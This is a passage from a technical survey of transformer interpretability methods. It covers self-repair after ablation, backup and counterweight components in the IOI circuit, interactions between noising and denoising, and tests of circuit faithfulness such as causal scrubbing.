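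$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta C$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. Subtracting the head's contribution leaves 14.5, and rescaling by 1.02 raises this to 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rescaling therefore offsets more than half of the drop, even though no other head or MLP has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but said the figure shows a tendency and is not precise.

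The other mechanism is called anti-erasure. A neuron in a late MLP may cancel part of an earlier head's output, and stop doing so when the head is ablated. If the head contributes x to a logit and the neuron contributes −0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit changes by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the most active one made up for at least 10% of a head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. In a smaller model, the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

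Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was a manageable problem for finding circuits, because that only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. Self-repair could still cause borderline components to be misclassified.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu challenge the idea that other components react to an ablation at all. They argue that earlier studies could not have settled the question because each compared only the intact component with its complete removal. In that comparison, a later component that switches on at a threshold can look identical to one that responds in proportion to the ablation.

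Ahmad and colleagues studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average logit of words for the wrong one. In each model, the researchers identified one or two MLP neurons with a large effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the core.

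They then set each core neuron to a series of values. Let m be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. Any replacement value corresponds to a dose λ of the neuron's normal signal:

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

The neuron has its normal value at a dose of 1, the midpoint value at 0, and the value from the partner statement at −1. The midpoint value gives no information about which of the two statements is the input.

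Ordinary ablations also fall somewhere on this scale. For example, if a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, then:

| Value given to the neuron | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation does not remove this neuron's signal. On the true statement, it pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does, and on the false statement, it doubles the normal signal. Mean ablation gives a dose that is near zero on average but varies between prompts. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for one IOI name mover and found that the mean-ablation dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs.

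### The affine law

To see how the rest of the network responds, Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 directions in later parts of the four models, most of them single neurons. They chose these in advance because their output weights raise or lower the logits of words related to truth or falsity. At each dose, they replaced a direction's activation with its value for the partner statement and recorded E, the resulting fall in the verdict score. E is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it.

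They found that between doses of −1 and 1, the result was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes when the core gives no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A direction with negative γ is a counterweight, since its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A direction with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. One counterweight in Gemma, a neuron associated with the word "wrong", lowered the score on true statements by 1.42 in the intact model but raised it by 0.47 after a full swap of the core.

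Of the 81 directions, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) followed the law by the paper's criterion. On this account, the counterweights already opposed the core before the ablation, and the ablation only leaves their effect unopposed.

The criterion requires only that the slope differ reliably from zero, which does not establish that the response is linear. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the direction's range, but a curve through the same three points predicted the results better. They acknowledge this and claim only that a line is a good first approximation. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off.

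The results also average over hundreds of prompts, so if a component switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each prompt, its average response could still be a smooth slope. The data therefore count against a switch with one fixed threshold, but not against one whose threshold varies by prompt.

Ahmad and colleagues can partly predict the size of the response from the weights alone, which they take as further evidence that it is part of the network's normal wiring. Across the four models, the size of γ had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with how well a direction's input weights align with the core's output. But this does not separate the two explanations, because a backup that switches on would also need input weights that detect the core's signal.

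LayerNorm could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the three models where Ahmad and colleagues checked one prominent counterweight each, so self-repair here was not mainly due to rescaling. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure, because a swap replaces the core's output with another of similar or larger size and need not shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues say their bound does not apply to deletions.

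### Does the law hold in the IOI circuit?

In the main experiments, the researchers studied one task, measured the verdict at one token position, and chose the directions themselves. To test components that others had chosen, they used the IOI circuit. They swapped two of its three name movers, both in layer 9, between sentences with the names exchanged. Ten other heads in the circuit are in later layers, so the swap can affect them.

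Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights: five backup heads, the third name mover and the copy-suppression head 10.7, whose slope was seven times as steep as the next steepest. Two more backup heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 10.7, so part of the core's influence on 11.10 had been passing through 10.7. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also reanalysed the IOI heads in 2026, in terms of interactions between components.

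The count of seven depends somewhat on including the intact model in the fit. When Ahmad and colleagues left it out, two of the seven heads no longer passed, and a head that the swap can't directly affect did pass.

The word "counterweight" can also mislead, because it suggests that a head opposed the right answer in the intact model. A negative slope means only that the head contributes more when the name movers contribute less. Head 10.7 did oppose the right answer in the intact model, but a backup head could have helped a little there and then helped more when the name movers contributed less.

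### Finding backup components

Researchers who think in terms of backups have meanwhile developed better ways to find them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component to any score that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice:

score = effect of ablating the candidate after removing the main components − effect of ablating it in the intact model

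A backup should get a high score because ablating it matters much more once the main components are gone. On the IOI circuit, where the main components were the three name movers, a randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. With the best score computed from the intact model alone, this happened 67% of the time. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is no better than guessing. So the method detects a response to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

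They also tested whether the backups cause the repair. Removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. This is strong evidence, from an intervention rather than a correlation, that the backups cause part of the recovery.

But the same measurements fit a gradual response better than backup heads that stay inactive until needed. The backup heads together contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and their contribution grew step by step as the researchers removed more name movers.

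The method works less well outside the IOI backups. Higher scores went with more measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on several kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected completed a circuit for repeated text better than random heads did. They also did better than the model's next most active induction heads, a stronger comparison, in five of the eight.

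*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that induction heads undergo self-repair, contrary to Rushing and Nanda's impression that they do not. It compares ablating five induction heads with ablating the larger group they belong to, and finds the most extreme compensation in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large.

### How much repair comes from each source?

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablate the heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task. The repair is the loss of those heads' direct contribution minus the fall in the margin. It equals exactly the sum of three changes: weaker copy suppression, a net increase from all other heads and MLPs, and rescaling by the final normalisation.

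In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32, other components for 0.51, and rescaling for the remaining 0.14. Gupta and colleagues call the 0.51 the backup response, but it does not settle the dispute over switches, because a neuron that lowered the name's logit before the ablation and lowers it less afterwards would also count towards it.

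They also compared six Pythia models that had trained on the same data in the same order. To make the damage comparable, they estimated the result in each model when the ablated heads' lost contribution was 0.5 logits:

| Model | Repair | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.55 | −0.05 (a slight rise) |
| Pythia-12B | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Judged by ablation, these heads would seem to do nothing useful in the small model, while in the large one the measured effect is roughly three-quarters of their direct contribution. One reason is that the small model normally applies much more copy suppression, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2, so it has more suppression to release when the heads are ablated. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since McGrath and colleagues found 70% restoration in a 7-billion-parameter model, although they used another task and ablated entire layers.

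### What self-repair implies for complete mediation

Whether a backup switches on or a standing opposition is released makes a large difference to what the ablated component was doing. Suppose a name mover contributes 3 to the margin, and ablating it lowers the margin from 3 to 2.8. Both explanations can produce these numbers:

| | Name mover | Responding component | Rest of the network | Margin |
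|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, after ablation | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Counterweight, intact model | 3 | −2.8 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Counterweight, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

If the compensating part is a backup, the name mover produces the entire margin in the intact model, and the ablation badly understates its role. If it is a counterweight, however, the ablation correctly measures the name mover's total effect. The name mover adds 3 to the margin and the counterweight removes 2.8, leaving a net gain of 0.2. The rest of the margin reaches the output by another path, even in the intact model.

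Complete mediation fails in both cases. With the name mover fixed at its ablated value, the model still finds the right name, so information about the prompt must reach the output by another route. But a dormant backup resembles Pearl's aspirin patient, in that its effect is absent under one condition and present under another, so one could still claim that the name mover carries the whole effect under normal conditions. That weaker claim is also false if the counterweight explanation is right.

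Replacing the name mover's activation with one from a sentence with the names exchanged can help distinguish a backup from a counterweight. The name mover then contributes −3. A backup that responds only to a missing signal stays off, so the margin becomes −3. A counterweight flips to +2.8, and with another 2.8 from the rest of the network, the margin is still positive, at 2.6. The test is inconclusive if the backup also responds to a wrong signal.

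Ahmad and colleagues used such a swap to study true and false statements, and they report that the core carries 52.7% to 56.6% of the model's total effect on the verdict. On their scale, 100% means that the swap reduces the score to zero. A complete mediator would reach 200%, because swapping it would produce the partner statement's score and reverse the verdict. On the recovery scale introduced with activation patching, complete mediation is 100%, so the core's share is only 26% to 28%. All four models still gave the right verdict on average after the swap.

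These shares were measured after the counterweights responded, so the core's direct contribution may be larger. A researcher can separate that contribution from the response by holding the later components at their normal activations while changing the core, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads. This measures something different, however, because a network whose later components cannot respond does not behave as it does on ordinary prompts.

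## Can one component's effect be separated from the rest of the network?

The effect of changing one component usually can't be completely separated from the rest of the network, because it depends on what the other components are computing at the time. The same attention head can therefore look essential in one experiment and useless in another. Self-repair is one source of this dependence, but it also arises when two components do the same job or when each needs the other. Researchers can measure the size of the dependence for a given component and pair of prompts, and it is sometimes close to zero.

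### Overdetermination and preemption

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken the bottle, philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, they call it preemption. In both cases the bottle breaks even if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw appears to make no difference in a test that removes one cause at a time.

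An OR gate, which is on when at least one of its inputs is on, has the structure of overdetermination. An AND gate needs both inputs, as in the "Nobel Peace" example from the background section. The table shows what a researcher finds by patching one input at a time, if the corrupted prompt turns off every input that the clean prompt turns on:

| Structure | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
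|---|---|---|
| AND gate | Finds both causes | Misses both |
| OR gate (overdetermination) | Misses both | Finds both |
| Main cause with a dormant backup (preemption) | Misses both | Finds only the main cause |

The first two rows come from Heimersheim and Nanda. In preemption, noising the main cause activates the backup, which hides the damage. Denoising the backup doesn't reveal its role because the researcher copies its activation from a clean run, where it was off. To find the backup, the researcher has to remove the main cause first, as Gong and colleagues did.

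Mueller says that simple ablations would reveal the main cause in a case of preemption, but this is true only if the backup compensates partially. Heimersheim and Nanda think partial compensation is normal, and point out that ablating a head still has a visible effect even if other components make up for 70% of its loss.

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of the same behaviour usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. But a weaker version could still occur. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, removing either one changes the third only slightly, and a search that keeps only large effects will discard both.

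Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for gates in GPT-2 small by searching for circuits with both noising and denoising. They classed a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising found it and as part of an OR gate if only denoising found it. If both found it, they called it an ADDER connection, whose contribution adds to the others. On the IOI task, removing one OR connection had little effect, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two.

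The OR gates almost always received inputs from components with the same role, such as several heads that detect a repeated name. The AND gates usually combined inputs from components with different roles. This fits the idea that redundancy hides components from noising. The gate counts are less informative because they depended heavily on the search method. A method that kept every connection above a threshold found roughly equal numbers of the three kinds, while one that learned which connections to keep found mostly ADDER connections.

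### Why patching gives two answers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace the general problem to the recanting witness, which in a transformer is the residual stream just before the component. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains the metaphor. Suppose a drug changes a variable L, which affects the outcome both directly and through a mediator M. Isolating the effect through M would require L to act on M as if the patient had taken the drug, and to act directly on the outcome as if the patient had not. L is thus like a witness who gives one statement and then retracts it. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that, in a graph without hidden variables, the effect along chosen paths is identifiable only if no variable has this double role.

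Activation patching makes a component and its bypass carry information from different prompts. This is equivalent to giving a patient two values of L at once, which nobody can do. Noising and denoising differ in which prompt supplies the bypass.

Write Y(b, m) for the output when the bypass has its value from prompt b and the component has its value from prompt m, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define:

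$$\text{NIE} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) \qquad \text{(noising)}$$

$$\text{PIE} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0) \qquad \text{(denoising)}$$

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)$$

NIE stands for natural indirect effect, PIE for pure indirect effect and INT for interaction. Pearl's natural indirect effect, defined in the background section, is called the PIE here. The interaction is how much the component's effect changes when the bypass switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Noising is the more common way to measure a component's importance, and its result always includes the interaction.

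The total effect of the prompt also splits into three parts:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

The pure direct effect (PDE) is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), the effect of switching only the bypass. For Pearl's patient, who recovers only with both the drug and the aspirin, the PDE and the pure indirect effect (PIE) are both zero, so the recovery is due entirely to the interaction between the drug and the aspirin.

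If mediation is complete, the bypass has no effect at any value of the component, so the PDE and the interaction must both be zero. A reliably nonzero interaction therefore refutes complete mediation for that pair of prompts.

### The toy network with a backup

In the toy network from the architecture section, Y = 0.6M + 0.4B, so changing M moved the output by 0.6 whatever the bypass B was doing. Now add a backup term that contributes 0.3 when the bypass is on and M is off:

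$$Y = 0.6M + 0.4B + 0.3B(1 - M)$$

| Run | B | M | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Clean prompt, M noised | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Corrupted prompt, M denoised | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising M lowers the output by 0.3, and denoising M raises it by 0.6, so the interaction is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. The pure direct effect (PDE) is 0.7, so the total effect is 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.0.

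A researcher who used noising would report that M carries 30% of the effect, while one who used denoising would report 60%. Both measurements are correct, because M adds 0.3 when the bypass is on and 0.6 when it is off. M's effect therefore can't be given as a single number without specifying the state of the bypass.

The same formula can also be written as 0.6M + 0.7B − 0.3MB. In this version, M and B are both active on the clean prompt with overlapping contributions, and nothing switches on when M fails. A negative interaction is therefore consistent with both a dormant backup and two components that always partly overlap in function.

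### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and double bars denote the length of a change. The function Ψ maps the residual stream after the component to the final output. Its second derivatives, ∇²Ψ, measure its curvature, and the maximum is the strongest curvature anywhere between the four combinations of component and bypass.

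In the toy network, both changes have length 1 and the curvature is 0.3 everywhere, so the bound is 0.3, equal to the interaction. If M and B rose only to 0.5 on the clean prompt, denoising would give 0.3 and noising 0.225. The interaction would fall from half of the denoising effect to a quarter, because halving both changes halves the denoising effect but divides the interaction, which depends on their product, by four.

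A component's effect can therefore be separated from the bypass if the prompts are so similar that the component or the bypass hardly changes. It can also be separated if the later layers are nearly affine in the relevant range, meaning that they compute little more than a weighted sum plus a constant. The later layers can even be nonlinear in each input, as long as the effects of the component and the bypass add up.

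The layers after a component contain attention, MLPs and normalisation, all of which are nonlinear, so the second condition is most plausible for components near the end of the network. Measurements on the IOI circuit are consistent with this. Of its 26 heads, the three in the last layer have the smallest interactions, at 0.021 logits or less.

### How often noising and denoising agree

To see how much the interaction matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by noising and again by denoising. The rank correlations for GPT-2 small were:

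| Task | Change from clean to corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word changes | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year become 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names, none repeated | 0.509 |

Correlations were even lower in larger models. The lowest was 0.15 on IOI with unrelated names (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 on greater-than (GPT-2 XL), a task in which the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

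Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the differences to how close in meaning the two prompts are. This closeness may be hard to judge by eye, since the greater-than prompts differ in only two digits and still gave a correlation of 0.513. The bound concerns changes in activations, which can be large even when the change in the text is small.

The correlations also include every head in the model. Most heads do little on any one task, so some of the disagreement may come from heads with near-zero scores changing rank. This could matter more in larger models, which have more heads. The IOI circuit provides a better test because earlier work had established which of its heads matter.

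### The IOI heads again

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. In the corrupted prompts, three unrelated names replaced the original ones. Some of the results, in logits and with each head's rank out of 144, were:

| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Noising (NIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1st) | 0.294 (12th) | −2.281 |
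| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2nd) | −0.473 (142nd) | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19th) | 1.082 (2nd) | 1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133rd) | 1.214 (1st) | 1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144th) | −1.249 (144th) | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 writes the right name to the output. Inserting its clean activation into a corrupted run, where nothing else supplies that name, raises the margin by 2.575. Replacing the same activation in a clean run lowers the margin by only 0.294, because the rest of the network can still supply the name. Replacing head 9.6's activation in a clean run even raises the margin, so a researcher who relied on this test would conclude that head 9.6, one of the three name movers, harms the task.

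Denoising underestimates a different group of heads. Head 5.5 helps detect that a name has appeared twice, but this information is useful only if later heads can act on it, so restoring head 5.5 alone in the corrupted run has almost no effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the top 26 heads by noising include all nine heads that detect repetition or support that detection. Only one of the nine, head 5.5, is in the top 26 by denoising. The four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

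These averages are precise because they cover 1,000 prompt pairs, but they may be a poor guide to the effect on a particular sentence. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the size of its average.

Choosing more similar prompts gives a cleaner measurement, in which the two rankings agree, but it covers fewer components. When the corrupted prompts only swap the names, one name still appears twice, so the heads that detect repetition do the same thing in both runs. Noising then ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which it had ranked second when the corrupted prompts used unrelated names.

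### Interactions within groups

Researchers usually score components one at a time to rank them, then remove or keep a whole group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a group equals the sum of its members' individual noising effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million cross-interactions, and researchers can't calculate any of them from the 26 individual scores.

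The cross-interaction between two components is how much removing either one increases the other's effect. It is positive for redundant components, because each matters more without the other. The sign can be confusing, since the backup in the toy network gave a negative INT for M.

Mean ablation, like noising, can show interactions between components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it on two early MLPs of GPT-2 small in the greater-than task. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which exceeds the sum of the separate effects (0.891) by a cross-interaction of 0.216. An earlier account of the circuit had described most of its MLPs as a chain in which each depends on the ones before it. In a pure chain, removing one MLP should make the next less useful, so this result suggests that the two also do some of the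 same work.

Gong and colleagues found a stronger case in the IOI circuit. Removing the three name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times the damage of their individual effects added up.

The eight backup heads differ a good deal, however. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each head's noising effect changed after they had replaced the activations of all three name movers:

| Backup head | Behaves like a name mover in the intact model | Noising effect in the intact model | Change after removing the name movers |
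|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | No | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| 10.2 | No | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.359 | +0.596 |

Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers gained almost nothing, while head 11.2 went from harming performance on the task to helping it. So a head's behaviour in the intact model poorly predicts whether it will compensate when other heads are removed. The test may miss some backups because researchers removed only one backup head at a time, and the others could have compensated for its loss.

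Head 11.2 also shows that a component's effect can depend on the rest of the network even when noising and denoising agree. The two methods gave −0.359 and −0.361, so the head's interaction (INT) was only 0.002, but its effect changed by 0.596 when the name movers were removed. INT compares the head's normal activations on two prompts. Removing the name movers changes the head's input, so it can produce an activation that neither prompt would have caused.

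Some interactions are large enough to reverse the order of whole groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of different sets of heads with those from the corrupted prompts and recorded the fall in the margin:

| Heads replaced | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing every head did less damage than replacing only the circuit, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. If the effects were additive, the damage from replacing every head would have been 6.19. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the rest was −2.52.

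The 118 heads outside the circuit have no fixed effect on the task. Replacing them while the circuit is intact lowers the margin by 1.44, so they normally help. Once the circuit is removed, replacing them raises the margin by 1.08, because they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. An estimate of how much of the behaviour bypasses the circuit would therefore change, even in sign, depending on whether the circuit was intact during the measurement.

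### Compiled networks have too little interaction

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on networks whose correct circuit they know in advance. The tool Tracr makes such networks by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was zero to within 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs.

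In the other 30 programs, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. This is because Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if a later operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the two inputs, for example by comparing two counts.

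In the 99 programs, noising and denoising must give the same effect for every component. A method could therefore find every circuit correctly in these tests and still miss head 9.6 or head 5.5 in GPT-2. Good results on compiled networks can show that a method works when components' effects are additive, but they provide almost no evidence about components whose effects depend on each other, which seem to be common in trained models.

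### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction and use it as evidence about how a component works, rather than try to remove it from every measurement. Researchers could be sure of controlling for it only by searching over combinations of components, which is infeasible in large models. Measuring the interaction for a single component requires only the clean and corrupted runs plus one patch in each direction.

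They take this view from epidemiology, where Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that interaction often corresponds to a real biological process. In their simplified example, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation leads to cancer only if the reflux continues. If the reflux stops, the inflammation heals, so the effect through it is all interaction. High doses of radiation, by contrast, can permanently damage the reproductive organs and cause infertility even after exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect. Knowing which kind of effect is present helps a doctor decide whether removing the original cause would still help.

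In the IOI circuit, heads with different roles differ on these two numbers. Name movers have a large PIE and a negative interaction, as expected if other components can do the same job. Heads that detect repetition have a PIE near zero and a positive interaction, because they need other heads to use their output. Negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive interaction.

The interaction alone does not identify a head's role, however. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, but their relationships with the S-inhibition heads are opposite. Removing S-inhibition head 8.6 makes the induction heads less useful, but it also halves the harm done by negative name mover 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these patterns because researchers had already identified the heads' roles by removing them in groups, and they say that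 measuring the interaction doesn't replace that search.

*Slaying the Hydra*, a follow-up by Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), tests whether accounting for interactions produces better circuits. One of its techniques holds some later components at their normal values while patching the component under study, so that those components can't compensate. With ordinary noising, the backup heads as a group scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. Averaging over different choices of components to hold fixed reversed the order, to 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

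The full method learns which sets of heads to remove, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. The researchers tested it on five tasks in each of three models. They scored each circuit by the effect of removing its heads, giving more weight to small circuits, with a maximum score of 1. With one configuration per model, the method averaged 0.65, compared with 0.64 for noising each head separately and ranking heads by the signed result. After subtracting the damage to other tasks, the scores were 0.48 and 0.47. Tuning the full method for each task raised its scores from 0.65 to 0.67 and from 0.48 to 0.54, but the researchers chose the tuned configurations using the same measures, so the tuned scores are probably too high.

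Holding all eligible later components fixed made the results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it produced circuits that were more specific to their task, but removing them reduced performance on that task less. Starting with large sets helped on all three models. Interactions can therefore badly distort an individual head's score, as with head 9.9, but simply ranking heads by those scores still selects groups that perform almost as well on average.

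## Do published circuits still work when everything outside them is replaced?

Published circuits vary widely in how well they work alone. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four of them while every signal from outside the circuit came from a different prompt. They then counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model:

| Circuit | Task | Same answer as the model |
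|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the indirect object | 99.00% |
| Greater-than | Complete a year with a later one | 99.67% (valid years) |
| Acronym | Give the letters of an acronym | 87.67% |
| Docstring | Name the next argument in a Python function's documentation | 34.00% |

Checking whether the model's answer stays the same is a lenient test, because the model's margin for that answer can still change a great deal. Most circuits from trained models fail stricter tests. Some of these failures mean that the prompt affects the output through parts of the model outside the circuit, but others come from the test itself.

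### What a circuit claim implies

A circuit claim treats a set of components as one large mediator between the prompt and some behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out four ways to test such a claim with a clean and a corrupted prompt:

| Test | Starting run | What researchers replace | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
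| Removing the circuit | Clean | The circuit's activations, with corrupted ones | Behaviour disappears |
| Restoring the circuit | Corrupted | The circuit's activations, with clean ones | Behaviour returns |
| Isolating the circuit | Clean | Everything else, with corrupted activations | Behaviour stays |
| Restoring the rest | Corrupted | Everything else, with clean activations | Behaviour stays absent |

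Removing the circuit and restoring it are the two directions of activation patching, applied to the whole circuit at once. Together they test complete mediation. Most papers instead measure faithfulness by isolating the circuit, that is, by replacing everything outside it.

A circuit that completely mediates the prompt's effect can still fail in isolation, because its components recompute their activations from the inputs they now receive. The isolated circuit fails if a component outside it normally supplies one of those inputs.

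Four tiny networks show the difference. In each, M is the proposed circuit, and M, B and D are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The last two columns give the isolated circuit's output as a percentage of the intact network's:

| Network | Does M completely mediate? | Rest resampled from the corrupted prompt | Rest set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass: Y = 0.6M + 0.4B | No | 60% | 60% |
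| Missing supplier: X → D → M → Y | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Missing constant: Y = M × C, where C is always 1 | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Redundancy: Y = 1 if M or B is 1 | No | 100% | 100% |

A low score is therefore evidence against complete mediation only if a bypass causes it. Researchers can check this by restoring the circuit in a corrupted run, which means holding its activations at their clean values. Y then returns to its full value if the circuit was only missing a supplier or constant, but not if there is a bypass. A high score does not prove complete mediation either. The redundant network, an OR gate, passes the isolation test despite having a bypass, which is revealed only by removing M.

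Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit on completeness (the test for missing backups described earlier) and minimality (whether every part of the circuit is needed), as well as faithfulness. Some limit on size is necessary because the whole network is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit for everything it does.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which also tests claims about what each component represents. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, summarise it as two requirements:

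1. If an explanation treats two activations of a component as having the same meaning, researchers must be able to swap them without hurting performance.
2. If an explanation treats a component as irrelevant, researchers must be able to give it any value that it takes on ordinary text.

Suppose a researcher thinks a neuron records only whether a Python string opened with a single or a double quotation mark. To test this on a prompt with a double mark, the researcher replaces the neuron's activation with its value on another prompt with a double mark. The researcher also replaces the activation of each component considered irrelevant with its value on random text, then measures how much performance falls.

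Swapping a neuron's value for another that supposedly means the same thing will damage the model's output if the neuron's activation also reflects the length of the text and later layers use that information. An ordinary isolation test would miss the problem because it doesn't make this swap.

The second requirement is a demanding form of the isolation test. The first is about what the activations mean, so a circuit can fail it and still carry the prompt's whole effect. Full causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues point out that this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

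### Formal tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns similar criteria into statistical tests and applies them to two synthetic circuits compiled with Tracr and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. Of those four, the IOI and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small. The docstring circuit and an induction circuit, which continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text, come from much smaller models.

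The three strictest tests were:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the whole model should each get the higher score on roughly half of the prompts, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
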